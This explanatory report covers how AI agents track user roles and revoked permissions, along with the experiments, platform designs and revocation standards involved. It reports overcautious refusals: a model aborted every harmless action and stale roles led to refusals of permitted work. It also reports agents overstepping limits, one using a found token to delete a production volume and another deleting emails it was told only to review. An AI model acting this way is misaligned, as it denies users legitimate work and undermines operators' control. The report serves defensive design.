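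The tool supplied the answer in the last column, so those results are evidence only that these models follow a trusted decision when they have one. It is less certain that they will ask for one. In another test, Qwen solved all 32 pairs with the tool when its reasoning mode was off, but only 12 when it was on. With reasoning on, it called the tool in 24 of 64 episodes and was right every time, but in the other 40 it answered directly from the extract. The gap was much smaller in a later test with a different procedure. Qwen chose to consult the tool in 58 of 64 episodes and solved 29 of 32 pairs, compared with all 32 when it received the decision automatically. A gap of three pairs is too small to establish a difference. A platform can avoid the issue by supplying the current decision without waiting for the model to ask.

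Choi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 the rules and 32 pairs, with no tool, and let it write out an analysis before answering. It solved 30 pairs from the full history and none from 256-token extracts.

Missing information explains the zero better than poor reasoning does. The procedure had cut the events that distinguished the two versions in each pair, leaving identical extracts with opposite correct answers. A person reading them could have got both right only by giving different answers to the same question and happening to get them the right way round. GPT-5.6 got exactly half of the individual decisions right, as anyone would who answered both versions the same way. With the full history, it made two mistakes in 64 decisions, both refusals of something permitted.

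Models can fail even when they have the full history. In a separate test, the four open-weight models received every event but had to answer immediately with a single tool call. They solved 2, 3, 2 and 0 of 128 pairs, in the order of the table. In another test, they had a more structured history and up to 2,048 tokens for analysis, and solved 32, 32, 30 and 10 of 32. The episodes and formats also differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, a developer who puts a complete log in the context and expects an instant yes or no will probably get unreliable answers.

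### Records that models keep for themselves

A session that lasts for days can exceed the model's context window, so agents commonly replace older material with notes. The memory study tested whether Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 could keep adequate notes on who had granted what. Each episode had 64 events. After every eight events, the model rewrote its notes, seeing only the previous notes and those eight events. The notes could be up to 1,024 tokens long, enough for a complete ledger of the grants, which never needed more than 833.

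The three kinds of pairs differed in how the agent might have lost its independent grant. Either someone withdrew it directly, it ended because an earlier grant in its chain ended, or it expired. Each case ended with one more revocation and a request. For comparison, the same models also answered using an exact ledger kept by software.

| How the other grant ended | Qwen, own notes | Qwen, exact ledger | Gemma, own notes | Gemma, exact ledger |
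|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct withdrawal | 24 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 28 of 32 | 28 of 32 |
| Cascade | 19 of 32 | 30 of 32 | 18 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Expiry | 14 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
| All pairs | 57 of 96 | 94 of 96 | 61 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The full history did almost as well as the ledger, with 90 pairs for Qwen and 86 for Gemma. Apart from Gemma's tie on direct withdrawals, every gap between notes and ledger was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

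A wrong answer could come from bad notes or from misreading good ones. To separate the two causes, Choi and colleagues replaced the model with software in the last step. The software read the saved notes, applied the rules, and worked out what would follow from each of four possible revocations. If it got all four right in both versions of a pair, the notes were good.

Qwen's notes were good for only 34 of the 96 pairs, but it answered 33 of those correctly, so its weakness was keeping the record. It still got 57 pairs right overall because the final question concerned only one of the four revocations, and notes that were wrong about one revocation could be right about another. Gemma's notes were good for 58 pairs, yet it answered only 40 of those correctly. Most of the difference came from the expiry pairs, where Gemma had good notes for 30 of 32 pairs and answered 15 correctly. The notes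 still listed expired grants, but with the right end dates, so Gemma could have found the right answer by comparing each date with the current time.

Gemma's notes on cascades failed for a more mechanical reason. Gemma often kept a grant but deleted the one it depended on, and the software rejected the result as inconsistent. None of the 32 pairs counted as good. When the software instead skipped the entries it couldn't place, it got all four revocations right in 31 pairs, while Gemma itself gave 18 correct answers from the same notes.

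The amount of space for notes also matters. In an easier test, where the relevant grants did not change during the episode, the four open-weight models kept notes on four permissions. With 128 tokens, none kept adequate notes for any of the 32 pairs. With 1,024 tokens, three did so for all 32, and Mistral Small did so for 17. A developer who shortens an agent's notes to save money may therefore delete the grants that determine whether a later request is allowed.

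Many agents store information in a separate memory system, which creates its own version of the problem. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five such systems. Each test gave a system an old policy and its replacement, such as a rule that one reviewer is enough to approve a software release, followed by a stricter rule. An agent then asked the system an ordinary question, received what it retrieved, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

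Some of these systems keep an outdated fact and mark it as invalid, which is useful for audits. In two configurations, the system returned the old policy to the model without the mark and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. When the system filtered out marked records before retrieval, agents never took the unsafe action. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts only reduced the rate to 37.2%, because nothing in the text identified which fact was superseded. GPT-5.6 had much the same difficulty with identical extracts. The rates for the nine models ranged from 15% to 60%, and stronger models did no better as a group.

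One of the two configurations behind the 43.1% was a product called mem0 with its normal filter switched off. With the filter on, mem0 withheld the old policy. But the filter works only if the system has marked the policy as revoked. When Shen and colleagues announced the policy change in ordinary prose, as an employee might, mem0 and two of the other systems recorded the revocation in none of nine scenarios. The best system recorded it in six, but didn't report the mark to the application.

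Guessing which record is newer can make an agent less safe. An early version of the researchers' safeguard assumed that the order of search results reflected age. On a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%.

These policies are general rules, not grants to a particular user, so the study doesn't measure how often an agent misremembers someone's role. There is fairly little research on that. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory in agents, calls permissions one of the least studied kinds of stored information and finds that authority features in only 72 of 435 works. Old notes can also make an agent too strict. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps refusing a permitted release because it remembers an earlier denial.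 The survey proposes running three versions of the same history, in which a collaborator keeps access, loses it, or loses it and gets it back. An agent that simply became more cautious after every revocation would fail the third.

### Advisory and binding checks

If models can't reliably keep track of permissions, their decisions need to be checked. A check is advisory if the model or its program can go ahead regardless of the result, and binding if the action can't take effect without approval. The backend checks described earlier are binding, at least for requests that pass through them.

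ResidualAuth's enforcement runs compare advisory and binding checks. For each action, *A* = 1 if the model attempts it, *Y* = 1 if it is authorized, and *E* = 1 if it takes effect. With an advisory check, every attempt takes effect (*E* = *A*). A binding check blocks unauthorized attempts (*E* = *A* × *Y*).

Qwen worked from short extracts in 128 episodes per mode and made eight unauthorized attempts in each mode. All eight took effect under the advisory check, and none did under the binding check. The runs were separate, so the attempts may have differed between modes. The zero follows from the formula, so it confirms only that the gate worked as designed.

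The gate did not improve the model's judgment. Qwen solved none of the 64 pairs in either mode. It also got half of its individual decisions from these extracts wrong, which is far more than eight, so most of its mistakes were probably refusals of permitted requests. A gate can't correct those, just as a backend check couldn't have reversed the agent's refusal of the purchase order at 14:00 in the timeline.

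A binding check can still go wrong if it relies on an old record, as the finance system's did at 11:20. In ResidualAuth, the gate always has the correct ledger. Choi and colleagues did not test an out-of-date ledger, and they say that safety with stale records remains unvalidated.

### The same question in working services

ResidualAuth is good at locating whether a failure lies in the information, the notes, the reading of the notes, or the enforcement, but its numbers are a poor guide to how often an agent at a real company would get permissions wrong. Its episodes are synthetic, and Choi and colleagues built them so that the current permissions would be misleading. Most of the pairs vary the names and resources within a few fixed patterns of grants. The main access results rest on 16 pairs for each model, the memory study used two models, and each open-weight model ran once per episode.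 The theorems cover a simple permission that people either hold or don't, without the groups, exceptions and conditions of a company's access rules.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports compatible results from a test with a different design. Five models carried out 18 tasks that wrote changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through a task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool to look up the status. The table shows the tasks that each model completed without authority when no binding check was in place to stop it.

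| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

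Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked some of the runs. The first column is a little unfair to the models, since in 22 of the 36 cases nothing they could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, an ordinary look at the data would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 still went ahead in 8, Sonnet in 9 and Gemma in 13.

A notice worked very well for the three strongest models, but a tool they had to call unprompted worked well for only one of them. This fits Qwen's behaviour in ResidualAuth, where it did well whenever it had the trusted decision but sometimes didn't request it. The notice also has to arrive before the model sends the final write. In 12 of Qwen2.5's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent that write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it.

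Models can also overreact to a warning. In a simpler study, Santos-Grueiro showed them the result of a purely advisory validity check and asked them to commit or abort. Qwen2.5 committed 207 of 215 actions that the check had flagged as invalid. GPT-5.6 committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless actions, giving as its reason the need for another check, which the study didn't allow. Sonnet committed no flagged actions and aborted 32 of the 54 harmless ones. A company that relied on such warnings would get unauthorized changes or unfinished work, depending on the model.

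Binding checks stopped every unauthorized change in these studies, provided the service checked the approval in the same indivisible step as the write. In tests where the approval disappeared between an earlier check and the write, the earlier check let every such change through. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause for a person to approve a tool call and then run the call without rechecking the approval or the data. In the tests, an owner changed something during that pause, and all 28 affected writes went through without authority. Even a perfectly informed model couldn't have prevented these writes, because it had no turn between the change and the write. An adapter that checked again at execution refused all 28.

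NIST is concerned that agents may look for ways around their limits, so what an agent does after a refusal also matters. In a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6, Fable and Sonnet fixed a bug and then tried to publish the fix to production after someone had withdrawn the approval without telling them. The binding check refused all 12 attempts. In 11 cases the agent published to a staging area instead, which it had separate permission to do, and in the other it stopped. The release instructions had named staging as the fallback, so the agents didn't have to find a permitted alternative.

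## Updating identity while the agent is running

In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the strongest models nearly always stopped once they were notified that an approval was no longer valid. In a company, someone has to send that notice in a form the model has reason to trust, and before the model acts on outdated information. Agent platforms differ a lot in how they let companies do this.

After transferring from finance to procurement at 11:00, the user asks the agent at 14:00 to approve a purchase order, which procurement staff may do but finance administrators may not. A developer can handle the user's role in four ways.

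| Design | Who triggers an update | How old the role can be | Main cost | Response at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role written once, at the start | Nobody | As old as the session | A new session after a change | Refuses, citing the finance role |
| Role rewritten at every turn | The platform | One turn, plus the age of the record it reads | A lookup per turn, and sometimes reprocessing the conversation | Approves |
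| Lookup tool | The model | Time since the last lookup | An extra step per lookup | Approves if it checks again, otherwise refuses |
| No role in the context | The backend check | As old as the record behind the check | Attempts that fail | Tries, and reports the result |

The first three designs change only what the model believes, so they still need a backend check behind them.

### Role written once

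OpenAI's Agents API, a service that runs agents for developers, lets a developer change the model, reasoning effort and service tier of an existing session, but new instructions or tools require a new session. Each session copies the saved agent's settings when it starts, so correcting the saved agent affects only sessions that start afterwards.

The developer can still send a message to the running session. If the agent is busy, the message steers the current turn, which is one cycle of work within the session. But in OpenAI's examples, these messages have the user role, so a correction sent this way would look to the model like something the user typed.

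Starting a new session at 11:00 would fix the role but lose the conversation, and copying the conversation across could bring back the old role. This doesn't matter much in a ten-minute session, but in one that lasts all day, a user who gets a firm refusal at 14:00 can't tell whether it reflects company policy or outdated text in the session.

### Role rewritten at every turn

Developers who run agents in their own programs have more control. OpenAI's *Context Management* explains that in its Agents SDK, a library for building such programs, the program and its tools can read data called local context, while the model sees only the conversation history, including its instructions. Those instructions can be fixed text or a function that builds the text from local context. LangChain has a similar feature, and OpenAI also lets a program edit the stored history before the model receives it.

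The program has to query the identity provider again each time it rewrites the line that states the user's role. If it reads the role once at 09:00 and keeps it in local context, the function will write "finance administrator" at every turn until the session ends, even if the role has changed. A long-running agent needs the update before each call to the model, because an agent that works overnight on one request may complete only one turn.

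Updates can be expensive because of prompt caching. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* gives the order of that text as tool definitions, then the system prompt with the developer's instructions, then the messages. Changing a role in the system prompt therefore means processing the whole conversation again. The 11:00 transfer would cause this only once, because the role line would stay the same afterward and match the cache. But if a developer added the time of the lookup, as in "role as of 13:58", the line would change at every turn and the conversation would be reprocessed each time.

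Anthropic's alternative is to append a system message to the conversation, which leaves the old role in the context and adds a correction below it. This message has the authority of the operator, the company running the application, and takes precedence over earlier system messages. The developer can also use a system message to withdraw a tool, such as the one for changing bank details.

A beta option hides an appended message from the model as soon as a later user message or tool result arrives. A program could use it to attach the current role at every step without accumulating old copies. If the program stopped attaching the role, and the system prompt didn't contain one, the model's context would have no role rather than an outdated one. This is similar to giving the role an expiry time, which identity metadata normally lacks.

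Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, keeps the same system prompt throughout a session but accepts appended system messages. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, these messages reach only the main thread, so sub-agents already at work would keep the role they started with. Anthropic also rejects a system message sent on its own while the session is waiting for an answer to a tool call. If the user changes jobs during a three-hour wait for a manager's approval, the correction has to wait until the manager responds.

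### A lookup tool

A developer can let the model look up the user's role with a tool instead of putting the role in the model's context. In OpenAI's example of a lookup tool, which returns the user's age, the model supplies no arguments, and the code takes the user's identity from local context. A role lookup should work the same way, because a tool that accepted a name would return the role of any user the model named.

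The answer may be current when it arrives, but after that it is text in the conversation and doesn't update. If the user's role has changed since the lookup, a role the model looked up at 09:05 is as wrong at 14:00 as one the platform wrote at 09:00. The model has to look the role up again, and little prompts it to do so. Its only input is the conversation, so it can't tell a five-hour gap from a five-second one unless software adds the time.

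The experiments already described suggest that models can't be relied on to re-check unprompted. Most of Santos-Grueiro's models usually didn't use the status tool after the change, and in ResidualAuth Gemma often misjudged grants whose expiry dates it had noted correctly. Neither result isolates the effect of elapsed time, so it is still unclear whether a model that read "five hours have passed" would look up the role again. Anthropic lists a "freshness note" as one use of its system messages. A note such as "role last checked at 09:05, time now 14:00" would at least give the model a reason to check.

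### No role in the context

In the remaining design, the backend decides what the agent can access, and the model has no role in the decision. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an example built on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, in which an agent answers questions from sales and finance staff. The agent has no direct access to the customer database. When a user signs in, software writes the user's department into signed tokens. The agent exchanges one of these tokens for temporary database credentials that open only that department's records. A malicious instruction can't widen this access, because the database service rejects any request for other departments' records.

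The temporary credentials last 15 minutes, but the department in them dates from when the sign-in token was issued. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* gives 60 minutes as the default lifetime of an access token. Suppose the token exchanged for database credentials also lasts 60 minutes, and the user signed in at 10:50. The agent can still exchange that token at 11:49, and the resulting credentials work until 12:04, 64 minutes after the transfer. With these lifetimes, the department can be up to 75 minutes old.

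Document search in the same example has weaker isolation because the agent's own code adds the department filter. AWS recommends separate document collections for companies that need stricter isolation.

The main benefit for the user is that the model no longer wrongly refuses at 14:00. It has no outdated reason to decline, so it tries to approve the purchase order and succeeds if the backend has the new role. But it can't plan around a limit it has no information about. If asked to change a hundred suppliers' bank details, it would fail on the first and might be unable to explain why.

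An agent that learns its limits from errors may try to get around those limits. *AI agents don't need to break in. That's the real problem*, a post by the identity software vendor Zitadel, describes a coding agent that ran into a credential mismatch in a test environment in April 2026. The agent searched local files, found an unrelated token with access to the hosting company Railway's whole infrastructure interface, and deleted a production storage volume in nine seconds. Nobody had revoked anything, but an agent whose credential is refused after a role change would be in much the same position.

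Long sessions probably work best with both a binding backend check and a role that the platform keeps up to date. The check limits the damage, and the current role lets the model plan and explain itself. ResidualAuth supports this, since the models it tested answered almost perfectly when they received trusted current decisions.

### Identity in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to servers that provide tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and places it in the transport, the HTTP requests that carry tool calls, so the model doesn't need to see it. An earlier revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already required the program to send its authorization with every HTTP request, even within one logical session.

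Until July 2026, the Model Context Protocol had its own sessions, so a server could keep a record of who had connected and rely on it later. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the removal of these sessions and the opening handshake. Nwodo and Garg (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, point out that teams can no longer count on an earlier connection to carry identity or permission implicitly. This should help when a user's role changes, because a server has less old information to rely on.

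Permissions can still go stale. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, a reference that comes back as an ordinary tool argument. If the server treats a handle from 10:30 as proof that the user may see payroll, it recreates the stale session. The server should check the handle against the current token on every call. That token may also be out of date, for the same reasons as any other access token.

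### Whether a new credential reaches a running session

Anthropic and OpenAI both store users' credentials in vaults, separate from the agent's instructions, and insert them into outgoing requests, so the agent can use a credential without the model reading it. In principle, a developer could therefore replace a credential during a session without affecting the model. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* and the equivalent guide from OpenAI describe quite different behaviour.

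| Event during a session | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI Agents API |
|---|---|---|
| Developer replaces a secret used in the agent's sandbox | Takes effect without a restart | Takes effect only in a new session |
| Developer replaces a token for an MCP server | Takes effect without a restart | Guide doesn't cover running sessions |
| Developer deletes a credential | Takes effect without a restart | Session keeps running, and the provider's token stays valid |
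| Notice to the developer | Optional automatic message (a webhook) when someone deletes a credential or a refresh fails | None in the guide |
| Notice to the model | None in the guide | None in the guide |

Anthropic's service re-reads credentials "periodically", but its guide doesn't give the interval, so a customer can't calculate how long a revocation may take to reach a running session. When a credential stops working, the session reports an error and continues. The change may then show up in the model's context as a failed call, as it does in the design that leaves the role out of the context. To tell the model about the change, a developer has to receive the webhook, look up what changed, and send a system message.

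Anthropic's rules for choosing credentials could also switch a running session to a different credential. A session can use several vaults, and the service uses the first one with a matching credential. Suppose a session has the user's own vault first and a shared team vault second. If the same rule applies when the service re-reads credentials, deleting the user's credential would switch the session to the team's. The guide doesn't specify whether it does. Elastic avoids this kind of fallback by making the run fail.

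Sub-agents can also end up with credentials that don't match their instructions. On Anthropic's service, vault credentials apply to every thread, but a system message goes only to the main one. After the 11:00 transfer, a sub-agent could therefore have procurement's credentials while its instructions still describe the finance job.

### "I have been promoted"

If the user tells the agent about the transfer at 14:00, the model cannot distinguish a true claim from a false one, or the user from someone else, by the words alone. The claim would often be true, and the model might well accept it. But the user would gain from a false promotion, and the same sentence could come from a colleague at an unlocked laptop or from an email the agent has been asked to read.

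A program can identify its user to AWS's AgentCore with a signed token or with a plain user ID in a request header. AWS verifies the token's issuer, signature and expiry, but accepts the ID as given. If a company lets its users supply that ID, one employee can impersonate another by entering that person's ID. AWS therefore tells developers to derive the ID from the authenticated caller and to restrict which programs may send it.

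A role update needs the same treatment. The platform should authenticate the sender, and the content should come from the organisation's record. Anthropic's system messages meet the first requirement because only the operator's program can add them, but the developer is responsible for the second. Anthropic warns against putting tool output or web pages into a system message, since the model would treat them as operator instructions. However, for most models it also suggests using system messages to relay what a user types while the agent is working. "The user sent the following message: I have been promoted" would then have the operator's authority, even though the operator hasn't checked the claim.

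On IBM's agent platform, the context values given to the model can differ from the signed token. A program can update context values, such as a selected profile, without issuing a new token, and a web page with an embedded chat can change them before each message. This is fine for recording which page the user is viewing, but it seems unwise for a role, because a user may be able to alter what the web page sends, and because the model could be given the role "procurement" while the token still permits finance operations.

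A model may ignore even a genuine identity update. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to resist instructions hidden in tool results, and it warns that they may ignore a system message placed directly after a tool result. It also advises developers to state what has changed, because a command to ignore the user is less effective. For example, "The user's role is now procurement officer" is better than "stop obeying finance requests".

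The program can still treat a user's message as a reason to check their identity record. When someone mentions a new job, the program can query the identity provider, and if the record hasn't changed, the model can refer the user to an administrator.

### Finding the sessions that a change affects

Before a platform can correct a session, it has to know which sessions act for the person who changed jobs, and on what terms. Access tokens are a poor source of this information. *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments*, a post by the security company CrowdStrike, explains that the common standard format for self-contained tokens doesn't record how the agent and the user are related. A token issued to the agent has no field for the user. A token issued to the user has a field for the client application, such as Claude Code, but doesn't identify the particular task or session.

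CrowdStrike's examples show why that relationship matters. A programmer who starts Claude Code lends it part of their own access to GitHub, so the agent should probably lose that access if the programmer moves to another team. An agent that handles personnel cases has its own permissions, and should see only the salary of the employee whose case it is working on. If that employee moves, the agent should keep its permissions and continue working. A service that has only the token can't determine whether the agent should lose access.

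AgentCore fills part of this gap. It issues a token that binds the user to the agent, and AWS restricts each stored credential to the agent and user that obtained it. But the combined token works only within AgentCore. In AWS's example, the agent exchanges it for a separate token limited to the user's access before calling Salesforce, so Salesforce applies its own record of what that user may see. CrowdStrike wants a common standard and reports that participants at an April 2026 identity workshop broadly agreed that one is needed. Until a standard exists, a company has to keep its own list of who each session belongs to.

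### Corrections lost in a summary

When a session outgrows the model's context window, many platforms replace older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. Suppose the system prompt still contains the finance role and the platform appended a correction at 11:00. If compaction rewrites the messages but not the system prompt, the old role remains in full, while the correction remains only if the summary includes it. A summary could also preserve the old role when the system prompt doesn't contain one, for example by beginning "As finance administrator, the user asked for…"

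According to Zitadel's second-hand account, in February 2026 an AI safety researcher asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive, without acting. The session grew long enough to trigger compaction, the summary left out her instruction, and the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Her permissions had not changed, and the agent's access already allowed deletion, so the mail service did not block the deletions. Losing a role correction is somewhat less dangerous if a backend check reads the organisation's record, but no such check protects a restriction that exists only in the conversation.

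*Always-On Agents* describes two related faults in long-term memory. A summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on general recall. A summary from months ago can also override fresh evidence because the memory system ranks it higher.

The simplest precaution is to send the role again after every compaction. Anthropic's managed service emits an event when it has summarised a session, and the developer can resend the role then. Anthropic's guides to system messages don't specify whether those messages survive compaction intact, so it is unwise to assume they do.

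### Information the agent already has

All four designs leave the payroll file from 10:30 in the agent's context. A model with an up-to-date role might decline to discuss the file at 13:00, but protecting it would again depend on how the model behaves.

The data may also remain after the working day ends. Anthropic keeps a managed session's conversation until someone deletes the session. When the session goes idle, the service saves the sandbox, including any files the agent created. A spreadsheet made from the payroll file would still be in the sandbox when the user resumed the session in their new job. Deleting the user's vault removes the stored credentials but not the conversation or the saved files.

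The agent's sandbox normally holds only a placeholder for a secret, but Anthropic explains that if a program in the sandbox uses the secret to obtain another token, that token arrives in readable form. Deleting the original secret wouldn't necessarily cancel the new token.

A developer could remove the payroll data from the history before the next call to the model, for example with the OpenAI callback that edits stored messages. On Anthropic's platform, changing earlier messages requires reprocessing everything after them, and on recent models it also invalidates the reasoning stored with later responses. The developer would also have to find every summary and file derived from the data, since *Always-On Agents* warns that a deleted record can survive in material made from it. After a transfer out of finance, it is usually easier to end the session, delete its files and start a new session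 with only the material procurement may see.

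## Telling running sessions that access has changed

A platform can correct or end a session only if it finds out that the user's access has changed. It could check with the identity provider before every step, or the identity provider could send a notice whenever something changes. Two OpenID Foundation standards take the second approach. The Shared Signals Framework defines how services exchange notices, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines notices about login sessions.

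CAEP began with a Google blog post in February 2019. *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, by CAEP's inventor, Tulshibagwale (2025), describes what services did before then. Some sent users back to the identity provider every hour or so, which interrupted people and overloaded the provider. Others forced all traffic through a proxy that checked each access, which added delay and another point of failure. Only the largest services could get identity providers to write to their proprietary interfaces. The final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications were approved on 2 September 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page.

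### How a notice travels

A transmitter is a service that sends notices, and a receiver is one that accepts them. In the finance example, the identity provider would be the transmitter and the finance system the receiver. The receiver requests certain event types, and the transmitter agrees to send some or all of them in a stream. Notices can also go the other way, so a finance system that detects odd behaviour could alert the identity provider.

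Each notice is a security event token, a short signed document in the same format as many self-contained access tokens. It contains the issuer, the intended receiver, a unique ID, the time of issue, the subject and the event. The receiver checks the signature to confirm who sent the notice. Unlike an access token, a notice must not have an expiry time, partly so that services don't confuse the two. The transmitter can push each notice to the receiver's address, or the receiver can fetch new notices at intervals, which is called polling.

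*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) allows the subject of an event to be a person, a "robotic principal", a device, a session, an application or a group. A transmitter can combine several of these. A revocation for a particular user and a particular application would end that user's agent sessions but not the same person's browser session, provided the receiver had recorded which application opened each session. Two CAEP events, "session established" and "session presented", help services build such a record, which ordinary access tokens don't supply.

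### Four kinds of change

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight event types, four of which matter most for an agent whose user changes jobs or leaves.

| Event | Required fields | Optional fields | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | None of its own | None of its own | The user's contract ends |
| Token claims change | Each changed claim, with its new value | None of its own | The user's role becomes "procurement" |
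| Credential change | Type of credential; whether someone created, revoked, updated or deleted it | Name of the credential, certificate details, authenticator model | The user resets a password |
| Assurance level change | Naming scheme for the levels; current level | Previous level; direction of change | The user adds a second factor to a password login |

Any of these events can also include the time of the change, what caused it (an administrator, user, policy or system), and separate explanations for administrators and users.

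A token claims change fits the 11:00 transfer best, because it can deliver the new role without ending the session. In one of the standard's examples, a user's role changes to `ro-admin`, and the event's subject is a single token, identified by its ID. But an agent's program replaces its token about once an hour, and an event about one token does not cover its replacement. If renewed tokens copy the role from the original approval, the transmitter should identify the user as the subject instead.

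Receivers have to interpret credential changes carefully, because the same event type covers both a stolen password and a newly registered security key. A service that ended every session after any credential change would stop an overnight agent even if its user had only added a security key.

### From the administrator's click to the refused call

In the earlier timeline, the company disables the user's account at 15:00, but the agent's last token works until 15:30. Suppose instead that the agent's tool server receives CAEP events and the agent calls the server every ten seconds. The times below are invented, but each delay could occur in a real system.

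| Step | Time | What can add delay |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator disables the account | 15:00:00 | Paperwork; the contract may have ended days ago |
| The identity provider signs a "session revoked" event | 15:00:02 | A queue of other events |
| The event reaches the tool server | 15:00:03 | Polling intervals, network faults, a paused stream |
| The server checks the signature and finds the user's sessions | 15:00:04 | Heavy load, or a different identifier for the same user |
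| Every copy of the server has the revocation | 15:00:08 | Slow copying between machines |
| The server refuses the agent's next call | 15:00:10 | The agent's own pace |

No call gets through after 15:00:00, compared with about 180 if the server had waited for the token to expire. If the server polled once a minute and its next poll came at 15:01:00, six calls would get through. Any of the delays could be much longer. In the standard's example of a revoked session, the event is issued 168 seconds after the revocation. Those are only sample values, but a delay that long would allow another 16 calls before the event left the identity provider.

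The token's signature remains valid after revocation, so the server has to keep a record of the revocation until the last old token expires. It can do this with little storage by keeping one revocation time per user and rejecting any token issued earlier. Microsoft's error code `TokenIssuedBeforeRevocationTimestamp` suggests that its systems do something similar.

### What the receiver does with a notice

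The framework by Tulshibagwale and colleagues lets each deployment choose how to process events, from treating them as informational to making enforcement mandatory. After the 11:00 transfer, a service would be following the framework whether it ended the session, kept it open but refused changes to bank details, or logged the event and carried on.

Narrowing access is usually the best response to a transfer, but it takes the most preparation. The receiver needs rules for what a procurement officer may do, and both services have to use the same definition of "procurement". Ending the session requires neither, so many services will probably do that instead.

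Neither standard specifies how an event should reach the model. If only the tool server receives the event, the model's context gains at most a failed call and still contains the line about the finance administrator. An agent platform could become a receiver itself and turn each event into a system message, such as "The user's role is now procurement officer". This would meet both requirements for a trustworthy role update, because the event's signature authenticates the sender and its content comes from the identity provider's record.

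The platform would be safer writing its own sentence for the system message from the event's structured role value than pasting in the event's explanation for users, such as "You're no longer connected to a trusted network". That explanation is free text from another service, and in a system message it would have the operator's authority.

### What conforming systems must support

A company that buys two products with CAEP support needs to know that they will work together. The July draft of *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets minimum requirements for this.

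| Area | What the profile requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Events | At least one of session revoked, credential change and device compliance change | Token claims change, assurance level change |
| Subjects | An email address or an account ID from the issuer | Naming one session, or a user together with an application |
| Delivery | Receivers accept either push or polling | A maximum delay |
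| Streams | Creating, reading, testing and deleting a stream | Proof that every event arrived |
| Response | Interpreting the event's fields | Any particular change to access |

All events must also carry a signature of a specified type and strength, and session revocations must include an explanation for administrators.

These requirements make the messages compatible, but they guarantee little about access. If one product supports only credential changes and the other only device compliance, both conform, but neither can use the other's events. The event for the 11:00 transfer is optional. A conforming transmitter might also be able to identify only the user, so that revoking the agent's session would log the user out too.

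The profile has stricter rules for managing the streams themselves. Receivers do this with access tokens that last no more than 60 minutes, and the transmitter must check whether each token has been revoked.

### Microsoft's version in use

Microsoft made its own version, continuous access evaluation (CAE), generally available in January 2022, well before CAEP was final. CAE works with Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider. According to the security company ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), Entra ID supports neither the standard lookup of a token's status nor the standard revocation request. Without CAE, an access token generally stays usable for its full 60 to 90 minutes.

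Microsoft lists five critical events that Entra ID reports to participating services:

- An administrator deletes or disables the account.
- Someone changes or resets the user's password.
- Someone enables multifactor authentication for the user.
- An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk.

The service then rejects the user's existing token with a 401 and a "claims challenge". An ordinary program would keep sending its cached token because the token hasn't expired. A program that handles the challenge instead skips the cache and sends its refresh token, along with the challenge, to Entra ID, which re-evaluates the user's access and may require a new login. Developers have to build this handling into the program and have it declare the capability when it requests a token.

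How quickly a change takes effect depends heavily on what has changed. For ERNW's white paper *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a researcher triggered each event three times at four services and sent a request every ten seconds until one failed.

| Change | Delay stated by Microsoft | Delay measured by ERNW |
|---|---|---|
| Account disabled | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | 10–30 seconds at SharePoint and Teams, 20 seconds to 2 minutes at Microsoft Graph, up to 5 minutes at Exchange |
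| All refresh tokens revoked | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10–20 seconds at SharePoint and Teams, mostly about 5 minutes at Graph and Exchange |
| User leaves the permitted network addresses | Instant | Immediate in every test |
| Group membership or access policy changed | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy updates | Not tested |
| Account enabled again | Typically 15 minutes at SharePoint and Teams, 35–40 at Exchange | At least 15 minutes |

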